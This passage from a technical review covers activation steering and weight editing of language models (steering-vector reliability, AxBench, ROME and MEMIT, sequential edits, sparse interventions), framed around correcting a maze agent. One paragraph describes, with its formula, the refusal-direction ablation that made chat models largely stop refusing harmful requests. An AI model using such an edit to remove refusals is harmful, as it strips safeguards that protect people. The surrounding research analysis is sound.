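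Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions when they came from different types of prompt. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. But a behaviour that was hard to steer with vectors from one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with vectors from the others. Braun concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts are unlikely to solve it.

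The results for individual inputs complicate this conclusion. With two different types of prompt, the same behaviours could be hard to steer while different inputs moved most. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual inputs were negatively correlated. So how many inputs reverse seems to depend mainly on the behaviour, but which ones reverse seems to depend partly on the vector. Combining several vectors, or choosing between them for each input, might still help.

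### Two predictors of failure

Both studies found two properties of the training data that predict reliability before anyone steers the model. The first is how well the training differences agree. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the differences dᵢ that researchers averaged to get it:

agreement = average of (dᵢ · v) / (|dᵢ| |v|)

Suppose four training pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Their average is (1, 0). The first two differences point in almost the same direction as the average, but the other two point slightly against it, and the agreement is 0.32. If an input responds to steering in proportion to dᵢ · v, the four effects are 3, 3, −1 and −1, so the average effect is positive even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the inputs.

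A behaviour can lack a single coherent direction because it has several causes. A maze agent might go after a useless key in some mazes because it mistakenly represents a door as locked, and in others because it tends to collect objects. These causes could require different corrections, and an average of the two corrections may fix neither.

Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposing parts cancel. In the example, each difference is about 3.2 long, but their average has a length of 1. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, agreement equals the steering vector's length divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The lengths varied by similar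 proportions in both groups, which suggests that inconsistent direction matters more than inconsistent size.

The second predictor is d′, which researchers can also use to choose a layer. Its formula is

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative states along v, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Suppose both groups are bell-shaped, with averages of +1 and −1, and the model shows the behaviour whenever a state is above zero. Adding v moves every negative state up by 2. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and the share of negative states above zero rises from 2% to 98%. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1, and the share rises only from 31% to 69%.

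In this simple picture there are no reversals, because every state moves up the same line. Reversals occur when the same position on the line means different things for different inputs, and heavy overlap between the groups is a sign of this. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ both predicted larger effects and fewer reversals.

Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably, probably because the same added text shifts every state in a similar way, whether or not that shift controls the behaviour. High agreement is therefore more informative when comparing behaviours than when comparing types of prompt. The evidence for these predictors is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

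*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored concepts by how accessible they are to linear methods. The scores predicted the largest effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

### The same method in other models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that had worked in the few models their inventors tried. All three control a model through its internal states, though none is an ordinary difference-of-means vector.

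DoLa aims to make answers more factual by comparing the probabilities of possible next tokens at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favouring tokens whose probability has risen. Among ten models tested, it clearly helped the original Llama, whose accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 26% to 32%. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the others, and fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. DoLa relies on factual knowledge emerging gradually across layers, so that comparing the last layer with an earlier one reveals it. But Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so the comparison did little to distinguish them.

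The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, a function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts with examples. Researchers add this sum to the model's state on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the whole state from a prompt with examples, and researchers use it to replace the state on a prompt without them. They tested 11 tasks on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and compared the results with those from ordinary prompts containing five examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that passed each threshold.

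| Accuracy relative to five examples | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The middle column overstates how well function vectors work, because for each combination the researchers took the best result across eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, using only 50 test words. In a 32-layer model, that is 2,048 settings.

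Function vectors are based on the assumption that a handful of attention heads carry the task. This assumption held for some tasks but not others. In one Mistral model, a function vector for naming capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Both methods also rely on the model responding at some layer. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. The researchers found no feature of model design that explained the differences.

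This is consistent with the agreement between Tan and colleagues' two models, because behaviours can rank similarly in two models even when a particular method works well in one and badly in the other. An operator who changes models therefore has to test the vector again.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

Even a reliable vector may be unnecessary if an instruction does the same job. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the options on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

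overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. This scoring penalizes a vector that inserts the concept but ruins the answer.

| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to internal states | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
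| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that researchers can use as a steering vector.

Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, but it steered weakly. Choosing autoencoder features that detected the concept better did not improve steering. Increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant with every method. However, the benchmark suits prompting, because it is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge. It may be harder to use a prompt to stop an agent from making a mistake that its instructions already forbid.

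Some of these rankings are now out of date. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name autoencoder features, which brought the features' score close to LoRA's. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's measures. One of them, A-PSR, trains a steering direction at every layer and varies its strength from token to token.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested whether that advantage survives a fuller count of side effects. In October they published a comparison of 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. These are some of their results for the smaller one, as changes on the two-point scales:

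| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR, the same method at one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but its answers lost over four times as much relevance in English. The researchers chose each method's strength on English requests, so the other languages test how well the methods transfer. Difference of means strengthened the concept by about as much in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. Measuring only the target behaviour would not have revealed this loss.

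Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, covering language quality, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. No steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without a larger average side effect. But that average weights every side effect equally, and some steering methods did less harm than the prompt on particular measures, so an operator who cares mainly about one ability could reasonably prefer steering. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which an ordinary prompt lacks.

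### Side effects on other behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. The researchers built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision, taking initiative and recognizing harmful intent, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Only 47 to 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers applied the reliable vectors at several strengths that kept the text coherent, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

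Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007, so the side effects come from the particular directions and not from disturbance in general. A single contrast, between longer, more thorough answers and shorter ones, explained about 64% of the variation.

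The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, which researchers sometimes use to check for side effects, explained at most 19% of the variation in those effects. It is also the same whichever vector comes first, whereas side effects often depend on which behavior is steered. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

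Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by using separate vectors for causing a behaviour and detecting it:

predicted effect of steering A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

Here v_A is the steering vector for A, and r_B is a probe for B a few layers later. The matrix W, which the researchers fit on ordinary text without steering, estimates how a change at the first layer will appear at the later one. The forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A. The method predicted the correct sign for 68–78% of the largest predicted side effects, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size, which depended mostly on how sensitive B was to steering in general. The forecast can help an operator decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace testing.

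### A test protocol

Suppose an operator has a vector meant to stop the maze agent from going after useless keys. The tests below go in order, and the first should use mazes that the operator did not use to build the vector or choose its layer and strength.

1. Test the vector on held-out prompts. Include new mazes, reworded instructions and a different maze format. The vector fails if its effect largely disappears when the wording or format changes.
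2. Record the result for each maze with and without steering. An agent that samples its text can change its move by chance, so run each maze several times both ways. Failure here is a good average with a group of reversals, especially in mazes the agent used to handle correctly. Even no reversals in 100 mazes is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, an agent making 20 independent decisions has a 46% chance of at least one reversal.
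3. Repeat the test with at least 20 random vectors of equal length. For a stricter control, shuffle the labels of the training examples before taking the difference of means, and scale the result to the same length. If some of these controls work about as well as the vector, its effect may have little to do with keys.
4. Compare it with a prompt, such as "Ignore keys unless a door is locked". Put as much effort into improving the prompt as into tuning the vector, and use the same mazes. If the prompt stops as many useless trips and does less harm, there is little reason to steer.
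5. Sweep the strength in both directions on a separate set of mazes. Plot useless trips, reversals and malformed actions at each strength. The vector fails if the agent's output breaks down before the useless trips stop, or if reversals increase along with the average effect. If the sweep leads to a new strength, repeat the earlier tests at that strength on fresh mazes.
6. Test unrelated tasks at the chosen strength. These should include fetching useful keys, solving mazes without keys, general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Failure is a clear drop on any task the operator needs. If random vectors of equal length cause the same drop, the strength is probably too high. If only the chosen vector does, its direction probably affects that task as well, and the operator needs a different vector or site.

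## Editing weights that many behaviours share

The operator of the maze agent could edit its weights once and then run it as usual. But the agent uses the same weights in every maze and for everything else it does. Long before researchers could try such an edit on a language model, philosophers were asking whether anyone could change one item in a network like this without changing the rest.

### Whether a network can lose one belief

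Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some connectionist networks don't fit the way we ordinarily think about beliefs. We assume that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that only some of a person's beliefs and desires play a part in causing a given action. Ramsey and colleagues called these assumptions "propositional modularity".

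Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, so all sixteen judgements depended on the same 68 connections and five biases (adjustable values that make a unit more or less active). A second network learned the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the belief that fish have eggs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

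The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks because Ramsey and colleagues seem to have trained them separately. Separately trained networks usually differ in many weights even when they learn the same sentences. A better test would start from the first network, find the smallest change that adds the seventeenth sentence, and check the other sixteen. Researchers who edit language models now run roughly this test.

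Behaviours that share weights can sometimes still be changed separately. Suppose an output unit has two incoming weights, 3 and 1. The input (1, 1) produces 3 + 1 = 4, and the input (1, −1) produces 3 − 1 = 2, so both weights contribute to both answers. Changing the weights to 4 and 2 raises the first answer to 6 but leaves the second at 2, because the two inputs are at right angles.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, similarly argues that something can be a distinct cause at one level of description without being a distinct part at the level below. For example, geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia even if the structure that realizes the gene has no special significance in biochemistry. Egan also mentions a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is distributed.

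Others looked for separate items in the network's activity, a reply Ramsey and colleagues credit to Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others. Each sentence, such as "Dogs have fur", produced its own pattern over the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people keep beliefs they are not using. That is a fair answer about beliefs, but a temporary pattern may be enough for editing, because a lasting change in the weights can target that specific pattern.

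The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that does not require separate parts. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark held that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Stich objected that this fails when another belief would have done the same job. For example, a detective might infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the morning train is out of service. If he would otherwise have reached the same conclusion from his belief that the village hotel is closed, the test wrongly counts the belief about the train as irrelevant. Researchers make the same mistake if they ablate one of two interchangeable pathways, see no change in behaviour, and conclude that the pathway was irrelevant.

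### New learning that destroys old learning

Even if it is possible to change one behaviour without affecting others, ordinary training may not find a way to do so. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on addition problems involving the number one, such as 1 + 4, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it only on problems involving two. It learned these easily, but after a single pass through them it was already failing the earlier problems.

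Training on the new problems adjusts each weight to reduce the error on those problems, without accounting for the effect on old answers. If old and new inputs overlap, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 do, the old answers change too. Mixing the old problems back into training prevents much of this, but nobody can retrain a language model on everything it has learned each time they correct one fact. Editing methods therefore use a mathematical summary of what the weights already do.

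### How ROME and MEMIT work

ROME, published in 2022, changes one fact in a language model by changing one matrix, W, in one feed-forward block. The block first turns its input into a long activation vector, k, and W then turns k into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Researchers call k a key, but this report calls it an address to avoid confusion with the keys in mazes. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris takes four steps.

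1. Run the model on sentences about the Space Needle and record the address k at the last token of its name.
2. Search for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris" when asked which city the Space Needle is in. The search adjusts v and leaves the weights alone.
3. Summarize the addresses that occur in ordinary text in a matrix C, by multiplying each address vector by its own transpose and adding up the results. C is large in directions that the model uses often.
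4. Find the change to W that makes the output for k exactly v while disturbing the outputs for ordinary text as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The column v − Wk is the change in output that the edit needs, and the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how strongly each input triggers that change. The product of one column and one row is called a rank-one matrix. In Llama 3 8B, W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so 18,432 numbers describe the edit. The edit is confined to this matrix, but it can alter all 58.7 million of its weights.

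MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. With the needed changes in the columns of a matrix R and the addresses in the columns of K, the edit adds

Δ = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹

Here λ sets the importance of preserving existing outputs, so MEMIT accepts a small error on each new fact to disturb those outputs less. It also divides the work between layers so that no single matrix has to change very much. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. MEMIT first changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of the change needed in the state after layer 8. It then measures what is still missing, changes layer 5 to supply a quarter of that, and continues in this way until layer 8 supplies the rest. The developers chose these middle layers with causal tracing, which has turned out to be a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

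### How much of an edit reaches other inputs

For any other address q, ROME's formula changes the output by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first part resembles a steering vector, and the fraction is the strength at which the edit applies it, which is 1 at k itself. So a rank-one edit amounts to a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, and its side effects depend on how strongly it applies to inputs other than k.

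Suppose C is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and both addresses have length 1. The fraction is then the overlap k · q. If k is (1, 0) and q is (0.3, 0.95), the overlap is 0.3, so an edit meant only for k that adds (10, −4) to the output for k also adds (3, −1.2) to the output for q.

The real C usually reduces this. Let k be (0.55, 0.84, 0) and q be (0.55, 0, 0.84). They overlap by 0.3 again, entirely in the first direction. Suppose ordinary text uses that direction heavily, so that C has 10 there and 1 in the other two places on its diagonal. Then

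(0.3/10) / (0.3/10 + 0.7) = 0.03/0.73 ≈ 0.04

and q receives only 4% of the change. The formula has moved the trigger away from the common direction and onto the one that distinguishes k.

The same term can also make things worse. If ordinary text rarely uses the shared direction, so C is 0.1 there, the fraction is 3/3.7 and q receives 81% of the change. C protects whatever is common in the text used to compute it, so it does little to stop an edit to one unusual input from affecting a similar one.

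C does not limit an edit's side effects when two questions have exactly the same address. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" are identical through the last token of the name, and a transformer's state at a position depends only on the text so far, so the edit adds its full change in both cases. To limit the damage, ROME's search for v penalizes changes in how the model describes the subject in general.

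A useful edit needs a large fraction for other phrasings of the same question and a small one for everything else. But the fraction can be too small for facts that follow from the edit. For example, "Famous towers in Paris include" doesn't contain the Space Needle's name, so the prompt's address may overlap very little with k, in which case the edit can't add the Space Needle to the answer.

### How well single edits hold up

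ROME and similar editing methods had almost perfect results in early tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested them on questions that the models had originally answered wrongly, taken from three ordinary question-answering datasets. On average, six editing methods corrected 38.5% of these answers in Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

Most of this gap came from the scoring. Earlier tests usually reused the exact prompt from the edit, with no instructions around it. They also gave the model the correct answer's preceding tokens as it produced each new one, stopped it at the correct answer's length, and gave credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues instead added ordinary instructions, let the model write its own answer until it stopped, and had another language model judge the result. These are the scores for separate single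 edits to Llama-3-8b on their questions. FT-M fine-tunes the model on each new fact, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory.

| Method | Edited question, old scoring | Edited question, realistic scoring | Paraphrase, old scoring | Paraphrase, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 88.6% | 56.6% |
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 98.8% | 57.6% |
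| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 87.6% | 13.8% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 36.6% | 10.3% |

Letting the model write until it stopped on its own affected ROME the most. In a sample of 3,000 questions without instructions, ROME scored 95.4% when the researchers cut answers to the correct length and 47.8% when they didn't. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered April 1st, then added that this day ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of these failures are more about when the model stops writing than whether the edit changed the fact, but an agent that outputs the right move followed by a wrong one still hasn't been fixed.

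The paraphrase results suggest that ROME and MEMIT do more than attach an answer to one string of words, since most edits that worked on the original question also seem to work on a reworded one. The drop in score on reworded questions depends on the benchmark. With realistic scoring on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, ROME's score in the same model fell from 87.7% on the edited prompt to 49.1% on paraphrases.

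Tests of side effects are often too easy. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the edit concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and the question used to check for damage is when London's clock tower was built. The overlap formula implies that such a question is among the least likely to be affected. It would be a harder test to ask where Stern was born or whom other photographers married. Yang and colleagues found that single edits did little damage to unrelated knowledge, which is reassuring about the model as a whole but is weak evidence about the facts nearest the edit.

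Editing methods are weakest at carrying a change through to its logical consequences. Two benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether related facts change along with the edited one and whether the model can use the new fact in a chain of inferences. On these tests, edits that successfully change the target fact often leave the model inconsistent. StableEdit, a more recent method, has the same weakness. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to make about 20,000 edits to a Mistral model. The model's score on the edited facts rose from 39% to 79%, but it reached only 37% on questions that required combining several facts. A version of the method without its main component left the model's other scores almost unchanged from before editing, and it scored 30% on the same questions. Editing therefore seems to have raised the score on these questions by about 7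 points, compared with 40 points on the edited facts themselves.

### Long runs of edits

An operator who makes one edit will probably want to make more. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, and average success fell to about 10%. With ROME and MEMIT, at most 0.2% of the edits survived in any of three models. Fine-tuning on each fact preserved 23–53% of the edits, but the models then answered only 0.4–20% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but fewer than 3% of the edits. In a smaller test with MEMIT, early edits failed as later ones were made, and the later ones also worked less well. McCloskey and Cohen's network had shown only the first of these problems.

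Liu and colleagues explain why making edits one at a time is so much worse than making them together. Basic methods calculate each edit as though it were the first, so their changes can pile up in the weights. In the worst case, the size of the weight matrix grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that protect the addresses of earlier edits reduce this to logarithmic growth. Liu and colleagues' own method keeps the growth below a fixed limit by updating the accumulated change Δ as follows:

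Δ_new = Δ + (r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here r is the change the new fact would need in the original model, and Δk is the change earlier edits already make at that fact's address, like the 30% in the example above. Subtracting Δk avoids correcting the same thing twice. The matrix A combines C with the addresses of all the edits so far. In exact arithmetic, the result is the same as making every edit at once, provided that each layer has a separate objective.

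Ma and colleagues' StableEdit stabilizes long runs of edits in another way. It calculates edits from gradients, which measure how a change in a block's output would affect the error. It centres and rescales them using running statistics from all previous edits, which keeps successive weight changes nearly at right angles to each other and limits their size. Early edits made later ones more successful because they improved the statistics. The table includes AlphaEdit, an editor designed to leave existing outputs unchanged. All scores are percentages.

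| Model and dataset | Method | Edits | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | Liu and colleagues | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZsRE | Liu and colleagues | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | None | 0 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | MEMIT | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 20,000 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 |
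| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | StableEdit | 20,000 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, WikiBigEdit | StableEdit | 500,000 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |

This is real progress on the problem that made ROME and MEMIT fail. The edited model also kept its general abilities. As the number of CounterFact edits made with Liu and colleagues' method rose from 1,000 to 10,000, Qwen3-8B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But the edit success rates are not directly comparable with those in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, because Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer is the most probable one, which is easier than requiring the model to write a correct answer and stop.

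An unedited model can also score low on unrelated facts, as the Llama row shows, so the 8.8% is not by itself evidence of severe damage. It is safer to compare points within one run, where the score fell by about a fifth, from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000. With StableEdit, Llama's score on unrelated WikiBigEdit questions rose instead, from 38.9% before editing to 53.8% after 500,000 edits, so the edits affected more than the facts they targeted. Perhaps they also taught the model the style of answer that the benchmark expects, which would be a benign side effect.

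Results also vary with the dataset, the model and the implementation. AlphaEdit scored 86.1% on ZsRE but only 6.4% on another dataset with the same model, and zero on every dataset with a Mistral model. Liu and colleagues programmed the same formula in three ways, and after 10,000 edits rounding errors alone had spread the scores from 81.2% to 91.3%. When many edits concern one subject, they also compete for similar addresses. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested a method for such cases, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

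Some researchers avoid editing the shared weights. LightEdit, which Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) describe in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieves the relevant new facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer. It outperformed earlier methods for continual editing on three benchmarks. Operators who control how the model runs may well prefer this approach, since they can remove a stored fact by deleting its entry.

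### Several routes to the same fact

Weight edits also have to deal with redundancy. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process a name before a model can answer a question about it. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model should answer "German". They let some layers process Merkel's name normally and gave the others internal states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the layers that had received the Gates states. They repeated this until they could drop no more layers from the set that processed Merkel's name.

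The study covered 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The processing usually finished early, at layer 5 on average in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, and nearly always took several layers. The paper emphasizes that these sets of layers have gaps, but gaps were much more common in Qwen, where 79% of the sets skipped at least one layer, than in Llama, where 33% did.

When the search could also use later layers, it found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and finished around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the facts, the start of one set could be joined to the end of the other. The search was greedy, taking the largest possible jump at each step, so there may be many more sufficient sets.

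Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses the later layers in this way when nobody intervenes. The alternative routes may go unused unless the main one is blocked. Their depth also depended on the method. When the researchers stopped feeding in states from the other name, Llama's alternative routes finished around layer 18 instead of 14.

Redundancy should matter more for removing a fact than for replacing it. A replacement can succeed by writing a new answer strong enough to outweigh the other routes' output, whereas removal has to disable every route that can still produce the old answer. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that when training to remove an athlete's sport targeted the wrong layers, models could often still select the sport in a multiple-choice question. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed when they change a necessary stage of the computation,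 regardless of where the knowledge is stored. They did not edit any weights, so this remains a hypothesis.

### From facts to decisions

Nearly all this evidence comes from editing facts. ROME, MEMIT and their successors rely on a short phrase, usually a name, to identify what should change, and on the right answer being the same every time. Decisions rarely meet these conditions. For example, the maze agent should fetch a key when a door is locked and ignore it when no door is locked. An edit to this decision must therefore depend on a relation between several parts of the maze, which no single token identifies.

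An edit triggered at some token positions cannot distinguish useful keys from useless ones. If the maze description mentions the key before the door, the state at the key's token cannot yet depend on whether there is a locked door, so the edit would have to act later, perhaps while the agent is reasoning, at a position where the two situations have different addresses.

Even there, the addresses may be very similar. Suppose they have length 1 and overlap by 0.95. With C equal to the identity, an edit that stops useless trips would apply 95% of its change to useful ones. Because the addresses are not identical, we could require the output for useful trips to stay exactly the same. But the edit would then have to rely on the part of the address that differs, whose length is √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. The change to the weights would need to be 1/0.31, or about 3.2, times as large, and it would disturb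 any other input that resembles that part correspondingly more. If the decision depended on a finer distinction, the differing part would be shorter and the change would have to be larger still.

GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the maze experiments, is a mixture-of-experts model, so an edit to one of its feed-forward networks has no effect on tokens that the model sends to other networks.

The best-known weight edit aimed at a disposition is much cruder. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction u in the residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then changed every matrix W that writes to the stream:

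W′ = W − uuᵀW

With u scaled to length 1, this removes the part of the matrix's output along u and leaves the rest unchanged. Chat models edited this way largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while most of their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. So a weight edit can change a disposition, but this one changes it for all kinds of request and does not make a model refuse one kind and accept another. The equivalent for the maze agent would be to remove its attraction to keys altogether, which would also stop it from opening doors.

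The tool-call vector for Qwen3-8B suggests something in between. Its effect is confined to one state at the end of the prompt, and ROME's formula can be used to store such a vector in a feed-forward block, with an address that triggers it. The address could come from prompts on which the model calls a tool unnecessarily, and C could include prompts on which it calls one for good reason. How well this works would depend on how much the addresses from the two groups of prompts overlap, which researchers can measure before editing the weights.

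### Checks before a weight edit counts as done

If an operator edits the maze agent to ignore useless keys, the tests for a steering vector apply to that edit too. The control is a random rank-one change of the same size, and the edit should also be compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. Because the edit permanently changes shared weights, it should do clearly better than an instruction, which the operator can delete. It should also pass the following checks on mazes that weren't used to make it.

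1. **The target behaviour in full runs.** Let the agent reason, act and stop by itself, and count the trips to useless keys. A lower probability for one move at one step is not enough.
2. **The nearest cases that should not change.** Calculate the trigger fraction for many other inputs at the edited site, and test those with the highest values first. Useful keys will probably be among them. If the agent still fetches the key in all of 300 mazes with locked doors, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.
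3. **Consequences.** An agent that ignores the key should also take the shorter route this makes possible, and its reasoning should not go on planning to collect the key. If it does, the edit has changed the action without changing the plan.
4. **Earlier edits.** Repeat the tests for every previous edit each time a new one is added, and track the size of the total change to the weights. Where possible, recalculate all the edits together from the original weights.
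5. **Other routes to the old behaviour.** Ask the agent directly whether it should collect the key, start it halfway through a written plan to do so, and briefly retrain a copy on unrelated mazes. If the old behaviour comes back easily, the edit has only covered it up.

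## Intervening in many places or training functions to stay separate

When no single site gives enough control over a decision, an operator can intervene at many sites at once. Developers can also train a network so that a behaviour forms in a part they chose in advance and can later switch off. Intervening at many sites works on existing models, while most methods of separating functions require training a new one.

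### Choosing many small changes together

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched the whole network for a few neurons that could make a model perform a task. They used 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or picking the fruit from a list of words. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the models usually failed without intervention. Here, a "neuron" is one number in an attention head's output at the last token. The method selects n neurons as follows.

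1. Record each neuron's average value on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. The difference is the proposed change to that neuron.
2. Multiply each proposed change by the neuron's gradient, the rate at which the correct answer's score rises with the neuron's value. This estimates the effect of the change.
3. Keep the n neurons with the largest estimated effects.
4. Make the changes, estimate the effects again in the changed network, and adjust which neurons to change and by how much. Repeat this up to 50 times.

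The last step is necessary because neurons interact. Suppose changing either neuron A or neuron B alone raises the correct answer's score by 2, and changing C alone raises it by 1. If A and B interfere with each other, changing both might raise the score by only 1, while changing A and C raises it by 3. Ranking the neurons once would select A and B. Estimating the effects again after changing A shows that also changing B would lower the score, so the method replaces B with C.

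The table gives average accuracy on six tasks whose answer is not in the prompt and six whose answer is.

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 33% | 63% | 43% |
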